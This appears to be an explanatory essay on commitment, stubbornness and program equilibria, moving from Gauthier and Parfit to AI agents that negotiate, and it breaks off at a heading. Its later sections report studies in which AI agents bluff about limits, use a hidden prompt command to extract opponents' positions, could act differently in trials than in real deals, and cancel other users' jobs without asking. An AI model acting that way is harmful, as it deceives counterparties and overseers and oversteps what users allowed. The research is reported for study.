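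Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including whether it lets the farmer give a sincere assurance. If a way of deliberating makes the farmer's life go best overall, it is rational, and so are the acts it leads to.

Gauthier doesn't think people should stand by every foolish promise. A commitment binds a rational person only if sticking to it leaves him better off than he would have been without it. We can apply his test to some of the dispositions that survive in the models:

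| Act | Payoff from sticking to it | Payoff with no commitment | Rational by Gauthier's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob rewards Ann for trusting him | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| A duopolist produces 60 after its rival cuts back to 30 | 1,800 | 1,600 | Yes |
| A duopolist produces 60 although its rival stays at 40 | 1,200 | 1,600 | No |
| A revengeful player rejects an offer of 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

The acts that fail this test are those that carry out unsuccessful threats. In Gauthier's example, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made the threat. He therefore shouldn't carry it out, and if he is too transparent to bluff, he can't make the threat at all. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence, and he admits that this result would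 embarrass him.

Yet the revengeful disposition is evolutionarily stable. Selection can favour dispositions whose acts fail even this generous test, since revengeful players hardly ever have to reject an offer. A policy that covers many encounters may also pass the test when a single act fails it. For example, always rejecting 0.2 does better than always accepting it if more than a fifth of proposers respond by offering 1.

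In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. In an example he calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. In his insanity, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too, even if it does nothing to convince the robber, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

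Gauthier revised his view in response to another of Parfit's examples. Two people are stranded on an island, and one enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only escape is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat too. He later held that people needn't stick to a disposition they know has made their lives go worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already saved the victim's life, and so had been good for him on balance. The revised view then still implies that the victim should keep the coconut and die.

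Gauthier and Parfit would both tell the victim to acquire the disposition if that is his best hope, but they disagree about whether the rationality of the later act should be judged separately. For Gauthier, a belief can be useful and still false because truth doesn't depend on how we reason. He denies that acts have an equivalent of truth, so an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. Parfit thinks this makes rationality depend too much on what is useful. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

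The ambitious firm wants sales, so 50 units is the best output by its own standards. The puzzle arises only for an agent that wants nothing but profit, has no false beliefs, and must still produce more than would maximize its profit once its rival has cut output.

### Policies, acts and riches

Some decision theories are designed for such an agent. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's view with his own idea of the resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was the best plan. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further by having the agent pick the policy that would have been best before it learned anything about its situation, and follow it whatever it learns.

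In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a donor who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. But if you know you won't drink, you can't sincerely intend to. Gauthier says you should form the intention and then drink.

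Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by their effects, say you should not drink the toxin. Their advice is similar in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever he did, so causal theorists take both. They nearly always find the closed box empty, and their opponents cite this as an objection to the theory.

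David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes, made the question his title in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). In his view, the predictor rewards people it expects to be irrational. Lewis also considered whether a predictor could reward choices that are irrational under the rival evidential theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. He thought not, because a convincing announcement that a choice will be rewarded makes that choice good news, and therefore rational under that theory.

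Comparing riches is also unfair if the agents had different opportunities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a host who gives causal decision theorists a five-star menu and offers evidential ones rotten rat meat or stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that isn't evidence for their theory. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the defender of taking one box replies that long-run riches are evidence if people face the same choice repeatedly. Her opponent objects that the people compared still weren't offered the same things. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which one does better than the other. He describes a sequence of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse.

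The complaint about unequal menus fits the duopoly well. The mistaken firm earns 1,750 against a rival that produces 35. A realist facing that output would produce 42.5 and earn 1,806. The realist makes the better choice from any given menu but gets a worse menu, because its rival produces 40 instead of 35. This is a reasonable defence of the realist's rationality, but it doesn't help the realist survive, because payoff-monotonic selection depends on what agents earn, including what they earn because of how others treat them.

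A policy-level agent whose reasoning was visible could produce 60 against a realist without having false beliefs or unusual preferences. How two such agents would act against each other depends on which policies each can adopt and whether one's policy can depend on the other's, as it can for programs that read each other's code.

### Winners that break the rules

Some successful types are harder to reconcile with expected-utility theory. The discriminating optimists who flood the market when they meet an outsider behave differently in two situations with identical payoffs. They still maximize a utility function if the outcome includes who the rival is. But we have to limit what the outcome can include. If we say that the collector enjoys swapping paintings, his circular preferences become consistent too, and the claim that agents maximize some utility function no longer rules anything out.

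Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, found a case in which no such redescription is needed and expected-utility types really do worse. He took Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, in which any utility function can compete, and added types whose preferences over lotteries don't follow expected utility. Only efficient outcomes can be stable, as before, but every symmetric game with two players and two acts now has a stable outcome, which isn't true when all types maximize expected utility.

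One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 10 while the other player gets nothing. If both players use the same strategy, they do best by cooperating two thirds of the time, averaging 3⅔ each. An expected-utility maximizer who randomizes must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, like the coin-tossers at the narrow door, and a newcomer can exploit this. In one equilibrium, the maximizer always cooperates with a newcomer who cooperates two thirds of the time, and the newcomer averages 5⅓.

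Von Widekind's stable type defects against anyone who doesn't cooperate exactly two thirds of the time. Against someone who does, he is indifferent among all probabilities of cooperating up to two thirds, but doesn't want to go higher. The newcomer can then get at most 3⅔. These preferences violate expected utility, because he prefers certain defection to certain cooperation, yet is indifferent between certain defection and a two-thirds chance of cooperating. If his coin lands on cooperation, he would rather defect, so he needs some of McClennen's resolve to go through with it.

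But the departure from standard theory is limited. Von Widekind's types can rank any two options, and their rankings are never circular, so the collector's money pump wouldn't work on them. His model also excludes some well-known alternatives to expected utility. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example, may refuse to randomize, and two of them may have no equilibrium in which both behave alike.

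Selection can also produce such preferences when individuals don't react to one another. *Adaptive Preferences* (2024) models evolution with some uncertainty shared by everyone and some separate for each individual. If the odds of the shared part are unknown, individuals in the model evolve to dislike unknown odds and to depart from expected utility when they face known odds. How they depart from it depends on what hidden actions they can take.

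A simple case, not taken from that paper, shows how hidden actions can have this effect. A farmer harvests 4 if he plants rice and it rains, or if he plants millet and there is a drought. The wrong crop yields nothing, so if rain and drought are equally likely when he plants, either crop averages 2. Someone who sees which region he chooses to farm, but not what he plants, will find that he is indifferent between certain rain and certain drought but prefers either to a coin toss between them. No expected-utility maximizer who cared only about the weather would have these preferences. The farmer has them because he is maximizing his expected harvest, which depends on both the weather and his crop.

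### One rule for many games

These types all evolve for a single game, while real agents carry habits of choice from one situation to another. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) let general rules compete across thousands of random games with two players and two acts. Players didn't recognize each other's types, so no rule could gain by changing how rivals behaved.

Some of their players had no definite belief about the opponent and guarded against the worst case. Among these, the only stable type was one that minimized regret, which is the gap between what a player earned and what the best act would have earned. Suppose act A pays 2 or 3, depending on what the opponent does, and act B pays 1 or 10. A player who maximizes his lowest possible payoff chooses A. A regret minimizer chooses B, because B can earn at most 1 less than the best act, while A can earn 7 less. In a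 population of regret minimizers, a regret minimizer averaged 6.63 across the games and a player who maximized his lowest possible payoff averaged 6.46.

Galeazzi and Franke present this as a case in which payoff maximization loses, but the losing rule picks the act whose worst payoff is highest. They note that a player with definite probabilities makes the same choice whether he maximizes expected payoff or minimizes expected regret. When each side has only two acts, the act with the smaller maximum regret is always the one with the higher average payoff at even odds. The winning rule picks that act, so it behaves exactly like an expected-payoff maximizer who thinks the opponent is equally likely to do either thing. In their simulations the two differed by less than 0.01, which can only be due to chance, such as how ties were broken.

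In the model, regret types also win if players lack a definite belief just 1 percent of the time. Their advantage is tiny, and it exists because the payoff types assume the worst case whenever they have no belief.

### What is left of the argument for coherence

An agent may benefit from a disposition that makes rivals give way, but have circular preferences that expose it to a money pump. If an agent with consistent preferences looked the same to rivals, it would win the same concessions and avoid the money pump. Competition should therefore favour the consistent agent, even where payoff maximizers lose.

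The argument depends on several conditions that competition doesn't guarantee. First, somebody has to offer the losing trades. A shopkeeper with circular preferences among three suppliers loses nothing if none of them ever proposes a swap. Second, the losses that consistency prevents must outweigh the effort it takes. When thinking takes a lot of effort, a fixed habit that maximizes nothing may do better. Finally, a consistent version of the agent has to exist, and in von Widekind's prisoner's dilemma no expected-utility type can do what his stable type does.

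Even where consistent preferences would give an agent the same advantage as inconsistent ones, they may be harder to acquire. The man in Schelling's Case gains from being completely incoherent for a few hours. He could have stayed consistent and been just as immune to the robber's threats if he had stopped caring about his children.

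## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

The man in Schelling's Case had to take a drug to convince the robber that threats were useless. A program's commitment can be easier to believe because the other side can read the code. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it its current name. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act directly. Each program takes the other's code as input and then chooses an act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

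### Cooperating with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob, each earns 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 11 and the other earns nothing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The programs match, so Alice and Bob earn 10 each. If Bob submits a different program to try to earn 11, Alice's program defects and he earns at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once.

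These programs cooperate only if they match exactly. In *49*, an interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space would break the match. Writing the same rule the other way round, as "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate", would also break it. Two people who write their programs separately would almost certainly end up defecting.

### Proving and simulating

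In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program does, not how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

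Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

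FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 11 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

Whether a program looks for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection can change the outcome. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a certain length with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of the mirror image defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem makes defection self-fulfilling. When FairBot meets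 its mirror image, their searches are symmetric, so both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its mirror image cooperates when in fact it defects, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects while its mirror image cooperates and gets nothing.

Running the other program may be easier than proving things about it, but if each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability without running the other, and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If the probability is 5 percent, two such programs go through about 20 runs on average before one cooperates without running the other. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A player who always defects against this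 program averages 1.5, while one who cooperates earns 10.

With three players, each run would start an average of 1.9 more runs, so the process might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many further rounds of simulation each program runs.

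### Almost any division can last

Cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for programs, named after a similar result for repeated games. Under this theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach through their choices, as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves even if everyone else tried to minimize it. All players submit the same program, which contains each player's part and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program.

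In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is 1. Suppose the common program has Alice cooperate 60 percent of the time and Bob cooperate always. She averages 10.4 and he averages 6. Bob can't improve on this, because if he submits another program, hers always defects and he earns at most 1. Alice could cooperate only 10 percent of the time, which would give her 10.9 and leave Bob with 1.

Transparency therefore permits fair cooperation, extortion and mutual defection alike, much as Herold and Kuzmics found for visible preferences that discriminate between types. Which one occurs depends on factors such as who can commit first. Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly publishes an unalterable program before firm 2 chooses its own. The program produces 60 units if firm 2's program produces at most 1, and otherwise floods the market with 120. Firm 2's best response is to produce 1 unit and earn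 59, while firm 1 earns 3,540. A leader that could commit only to a fixed quantity earned 1,800.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated selection among eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection was an equilibrium, but every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. That is encouraging, but none of the eight programs could require its partner to always cooperate while cooperating only some of the time itself, so the simulations don't show whether such extortion would have spread.

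### Racing to commit

If the first agent to commit gets the better deal, every agent has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who judge acts only by their consequences give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done. By "first" he means committing before learning of the other's commitment, which is not necessarily earlier in time.

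Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. Each can either commit to demanding 60 or wait. If both wait, they split the sum equally. If only one commits, the other gives in and gets 40. If both commit, they fight. The winner takes all 100, but each loses 50 by fighting, so with even odds each averages zero.

| | Bob waits | Bob binds himself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice waits | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
| Alice binds herself | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 |

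In a large population that meets in random pairs, fights are more common when committed agents demand more. When agents bind themselves to demanding 60, they spread until they make up 20 percent of the population. Fights then break out in 4 percent of meetings, and everyone averages 48. If they demand 90 instead, they spread to 80 percent, fights break out in 64 percent of meetings, and the average falls to 18.

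Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible commitments if checking the code takes time. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent before either can verify the other's commitment.

Agents who only want a fair deal can also come into conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 hours of computing time between their owners, Alice, who can use all of it, and Bob, who can use at most 50 hours. The Nash bargaining solution gives each owner 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead divides the time in proportion to the most each could use, which gives Alice about 67 and Bob 33. If each system has committed to the solution that favours its owner, each treats the other as a bully,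 and they fight.

Kokotajlo says he isn't certain this is a big problem. Serious threats are fairly rare among people, but he suspects they may not be rare among software agents, which can make an extreme commitment by changing a few lines of code. An agent also has a reason to think longer before committing, and it is an open question how it weighs that against the advantage of committing early.

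### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to make commitments depend on each other. A program might demand 60 but settle for 50 if the other program contains the same clause. Two such programs split the sum equally, and either still gets 60 from an agent that waits. But if the other program demands 60 unconditionally, the conditional program must either fight or give in, and giving in rewards the unconditional demand.

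Conditional commitments are already common in business. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which each side honours on condition that the other does, and shops' promises to match their competitors' prices. Price matching benefits the shops but not their customers, because undercutting becomes pointless and all the shops can charge the monopoly price.

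Disclosure can help when bargaining fails because of private information. In the painting sale, the buyer offered 60 and a payoff-maximizing seller refused half the time, although every sale would have benefited both. She can't simply reveal what the painting is worth to her, because he would then offer barely more than that. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton study disclosure that depends on what the other side has committed to. The seller's program could reveal her value only to a buyer whose program commits him to leaving her 45 percent of the gain. Every sale would then go through, and the buyer would average 33 instead of 30 and the seller 27 instead of 15. For this to work, she must be able to prove her value, since she would otherwise overstate it.

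Agents can also replace a fight with something harmless. DiGiovanni describes "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, Alice and Bob could agree to simulate their fight and give the 100 to the simulated winner. If they clashed, each would then get 50 on average instead of zero.

However, making fights less damaging encourages bigger demands. Once a clash is worth 50, an agent does better by committing whatever the other does, since it gets 60 instead of 50 against an agent that waits and 50 instead of 40 against one that has committed. Every agent then commits, and real fights become more common with anyone who refuses the simulation. To prevent this, each side must show that it makes the same demands it would have made if the other had refused, which requires verifying how a program would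 have behaved in a situation that never arose. The two sides may also insist on different substitutes for fighting, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

A "surrogate goal" works in a similar way. A company could build an agent that minds the deletion of a worthless file slightly more than damage to the company's warehouse. A blackmailer would then do best to threaten to delete the file, and if the agent refused to pay, the company would lose nothing of value. For this to work, the blackmailer must believe that the agent cares about the file, and the surrogate goal must not change how willing the agent is to pay.

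### Language models as programmers

For a long time, the programs in this theory were short examples that researchers wrote by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code didn't reveal the strategies' names, and 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Newer models have since overtaken o4-mini. This test is also easier than the problem a player faces in a program game, where the other program may react to the player's own code.

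Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and rewrite them after seeing the opponent's last program. They told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

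These results come from one model, with ten runs for each pairing. They may also have more to do with repeated play than with transparency, because the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied mainly on the history of play.

Language models can also supply the proofs that programs like FairBot need. In about two months, agents based on Anthropic's models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. A proof checker verified every theorem, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote the proofs. However, these proofs are about short programs.

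### What code reveals about a neural network

The code of an agent based on a large neural network consists mostly of numerical weights, and a rival can't tell from reading them whether the agent is stubborn or fair. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove what such a network will do. They also suggest treating the prompts people give to language models as the programs. A rival can read a prompt but still needs to know how the model will interpret it.

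A rival who has a copy of the model can run it and see what it does, without understanding the weights. But the copy must receive the same instructions as the real agent, and it must be unable to tell a trial from the real negotiation. Otherwise the model could cooperate in trials and defect in the real negotiation.

Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are then those of the ordinary game, so Alice and Bob defect. A company that publishes its model's weights but can secretly add an instruction before each decision is in this position, much like the owners who could secretly renegotiate a manager's contract.

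Partial information can still be enough for cooperation if it is about the opponent's identity. In a second set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues told each program only how likely it was to be facing each possible opponent. Programs that cooperated when they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a suitable partner all ended up defecting when this information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but all ended up cooperating when it removed 48 percent. Programs that insisted on certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

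An agent with an unreadable network can still make a readable commitment by handing the decision to a short program. The other side has to check that this program controls the outcome and that nobody can change or override it. *Smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain such as Ethereum, come close to this, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that they can inspect one another. Schelling's house buyer could deposit $5,000 in a contract that forfeits the money if he pays more than $16,000. The seller could read the contract without learning anything about the buyer's character. But the contract controls only the deposit, so it can't stop the buyer from purchasing the house through a relative or having someone else reimburse him for the $5,000.

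## Would competition among deployed AI agents select for stubborn or overconfident ones?

A smart contract shows a rival exactly what will happen to a deposit, but an ordinary AI agent offers nothing so definite. A company that sends a language model to haggle with its suppliers can keep the instructions private. The suppliers' agents then have to judge from its reputation and behaviour whether it will give way. Stubbornness can still help such an agent, but only under the conditions that made it help duopolists and bargainers:

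| Condition | AI agents that probably meet it | AI agents that probably don't |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are few enough to react | Two agents negotiating a contract, or a few sellers' pricing programs | One of thousands of shopping agents facing posted prices |
| Rivals can learn the disposition | Agents built on well-known models, or dealing with each other every week | An agent with a private prompt in a single short deal |
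| Faking the disposition is costly | Agents with a long record under one name, or with money at stake | Agents whose owners can rewrite the prompt before each deal |
| Selection follows material payoff | Agents that developers train on profit | Agents that users choose for being pleasant |

### Do the agents react to each other?

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models can work out what the other side in a negotiation values, but don't reliably get better deals as a result. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. An agent that opens with an extreme demand might therefore do well against such models even if it is neither stubborn nor known to be stubborn.

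Agents may also fail to react because they never take in what the others want. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Across up to five models and 77 scenarios, the teams generally did worse. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, for example, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent.

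Stubbornness doesn't seem to be the main cause. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, but runs where this happened usually scored higher.

In another setting, personal assistants had to agree on a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but when it acted, it had the request in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. It honoured the request in 56 to 68 percent of cases when the request was in view and in 19 to 36 percent when it wasn't. An agent's refusal to compromise can't influence a rival that places the order before reading the message.

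### Can rivals tell what an agent is like?

Agents built on the same model may share its habits, which could make their dispositions easier to recognize than people's. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of which pitted language models against hand-written strategies. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this went badly for them. Developers have since replaced these models, but knowing which model an agent is built on may still help a rival predict its behavior.

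Past behaviour is a less reliable guide if an agent knows that others are watching. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents who expect a player to repeat each act as often as in the past, in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. In one of their games, a player who announces a strategy and sticks to it can average at most zero points per round. By alternating between two acts, the player can win a point about every other round, because the opponent tracks how often each act occurs but not the order. In some other games, this kind of deception gains the player nothing.

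An AI agent might refuse poor offers until it had a reputation for toughness, then give way whenever a refusal would lose it a valuable sale. Its owner could make the change by editing a sentence in the prompt. If such changes are easy to make and hard to detect, rivals have little reason to trust the reputation, and agents that really are stubborn lose their advantage.

### Who does the selecting?

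Users may not select the agents that earn them the most. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair with either model. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If these users had chosen agents by satisfaction, the more profitable agents would have spread slowly.

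Firms can compare profits more systematically. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates three choices a firm makes when it delegates bargaining: how capable a model to use, which provider to use, and what prompt to give the model. A firm that tests prompts on thousands of negotiations could find that a stubborn one earns more, even if the firm doesn't know why.

Developers can select even more directly by rewarding a model for its profits during training. Training changes the model itself, so an owner may find the resulting disposition harder to switch off than one set by a prompt. It may also affect every customer who uses the model.

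### What has paid in negotiations?

The largest contest so far favoured warmth over dominance. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from 253 people and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental and a job. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

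The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, so the two sides could both gain by trading concessions. The estimates imply the following differences between a prompt that scored 100 on a trait and one that scored 0:

| Trait | Points earned across all negotiations | Points earned when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +259 | −61 |
| Dominance | +29 (not significant) | +41 |

For comparison, an agent that scored zero on both traits earned about 1,200 points across all negotiations and 1,804 when it reached a deal. Warm agents conceded slightly more but reached agreement more often. The estimated rate of agreement rises from about 57 percent at no warmth to 73 percent at full warmth. In the chair negotiation, neither trait had a significant effect on the value an agent claimed.

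Counting only completed deals would have reversed the conclusion about which style earns more. Even with all negotiations counted, warmth may not have caused the higher earnings, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The prompt that claimed the most value, which was neither especially warm nor simply stubborn, contained a hidden command that got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions.

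Telling agents to be aggressive had little effect in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also told their agents to ask for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

Training on profit produced a tougher agent. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from a seller agent that didn't learn. The buyer's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, or zero if there was no deal.

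At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. It then learned to open so low that the seller often walked away, and after that it opened a little higher. Later it returned to low offers but became better at persuading the seller, and it closed about 90 percent of deals.

In one test, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne. It opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and said "I can go no higher". The seller accepted $30. The buyer gained by faking a commitment, since it could have paid up to $56. Selection for profit may therefore favour good bluffers over stubborn agents, at least until sellers learn to discount what buyers say.

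Liu and colleagues also prompted some sellers to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer. Against an ordinary seller, a buyer based on GPT-5.4 closed 92 percent of deals and kept 44 percent of the gap on those deals. Against the stubborn seller, it kept less than 2 percent on completed deals. The ordinary seller averaged 0.92 × 0.56, or about 52 percent of the gap per negotiation, so the stubborn one would earn more if it closed at least 53 percent of its negotiations.

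This is some of the most direct evidence that AI agents give way to a stubborn opponent. It doesn't show whether stubbornness would spread, because stubborn agents would bargain with one another more often as they became common, and they might fail to agree.

### Aggression in repeated play

Repeated play gives opponents time to learn what an agent is like, but they may respond by retaliating instead of giving way. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. He then simulated populations of 12 agents in which successful attitudes spread until one took over.

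Each run started with four agents of each attitude, so each attitude would take over in a third of the runs if attitude made no difference. Aggressive agents took over in only 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, an aggressive agent averaged 1.9 points a round against a cooperative agent and 1.0 against another aggressive one, while cooperative agents averaged almost 3 against each other.

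Aggression did better when each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed by accident. It then took over in 14 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the combination of model and prompt. The rate was above a third in three of the twelve combinations, all with Google's models. Accidental defections can make cooperators punish each other, which removes part of their advantage.

These agents had fixed attitudes. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) instead let agents adjust their strategies and asked which rule for adjusting them would survive. A selfish learner tries small changes and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A learner using the alternative rule tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both players earn about the same, and to narrow the gap between their payoffs when they don't.

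In one game, a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so two players who always help each other earn 1 each. Two selfish learners ended up always helping each other only about 6 percent of the time, and mostly settled on not helping at all. When one of the two was a fair-minded learner instead, most pairs ended up cooperating. The fair-minded learner helps occasionally, depending on what its partner does, until helping also becomes the choice that earns the selfish partner the most.

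Fair-minded learners can invade a selfish population. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning is unstable in most of the classic two-player repeated games if learning rules change more slowly than strategies. If both change at a similar pace, selfish learning wins. For AI agents, the learning rule might correspond to the developer's training objective, since deployed agents could adjust their strategies many times before the developer changed that objective. In that case, the surviving agents would resist unequal shares, but they would also sacrifice some of their own payoff to start cooperation.

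### Being stubborn without being wrong

A stubborn AI agent doesn't have to believe anything false. Its owner can tell it never to accept less than $50, and it can follow that rule while estimating the market price correctly. It doesn't need the exaggerated view of its case that a person may need to hold out for that much. So even if competition favoured stubborn agents, it wouldn't have to favour agents that are overconfident about the facts.

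Factual overconfidence could spread for a different reason, if customers pay for answers without penalizing mistakes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic for money. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

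Each answer earned 100, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money on average. Accuracy there rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other market, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, yet every agent still answered in every round.

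Nobody told the agents how the market paid them, and they got no feedback, so they could not have cut corners strategically. Selection favoured prompts that led to short answers, and short answers were usually wrong. The agents never interacted with one another, so rivals' reactions played no part.

Leading models already differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer when they lack the information, but these differences don't show that guessing brings any strategic gain. It would bring one only if a model's rivals detected its overconfidence and changed their behavior in its favor.

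### Learning to mislead customers

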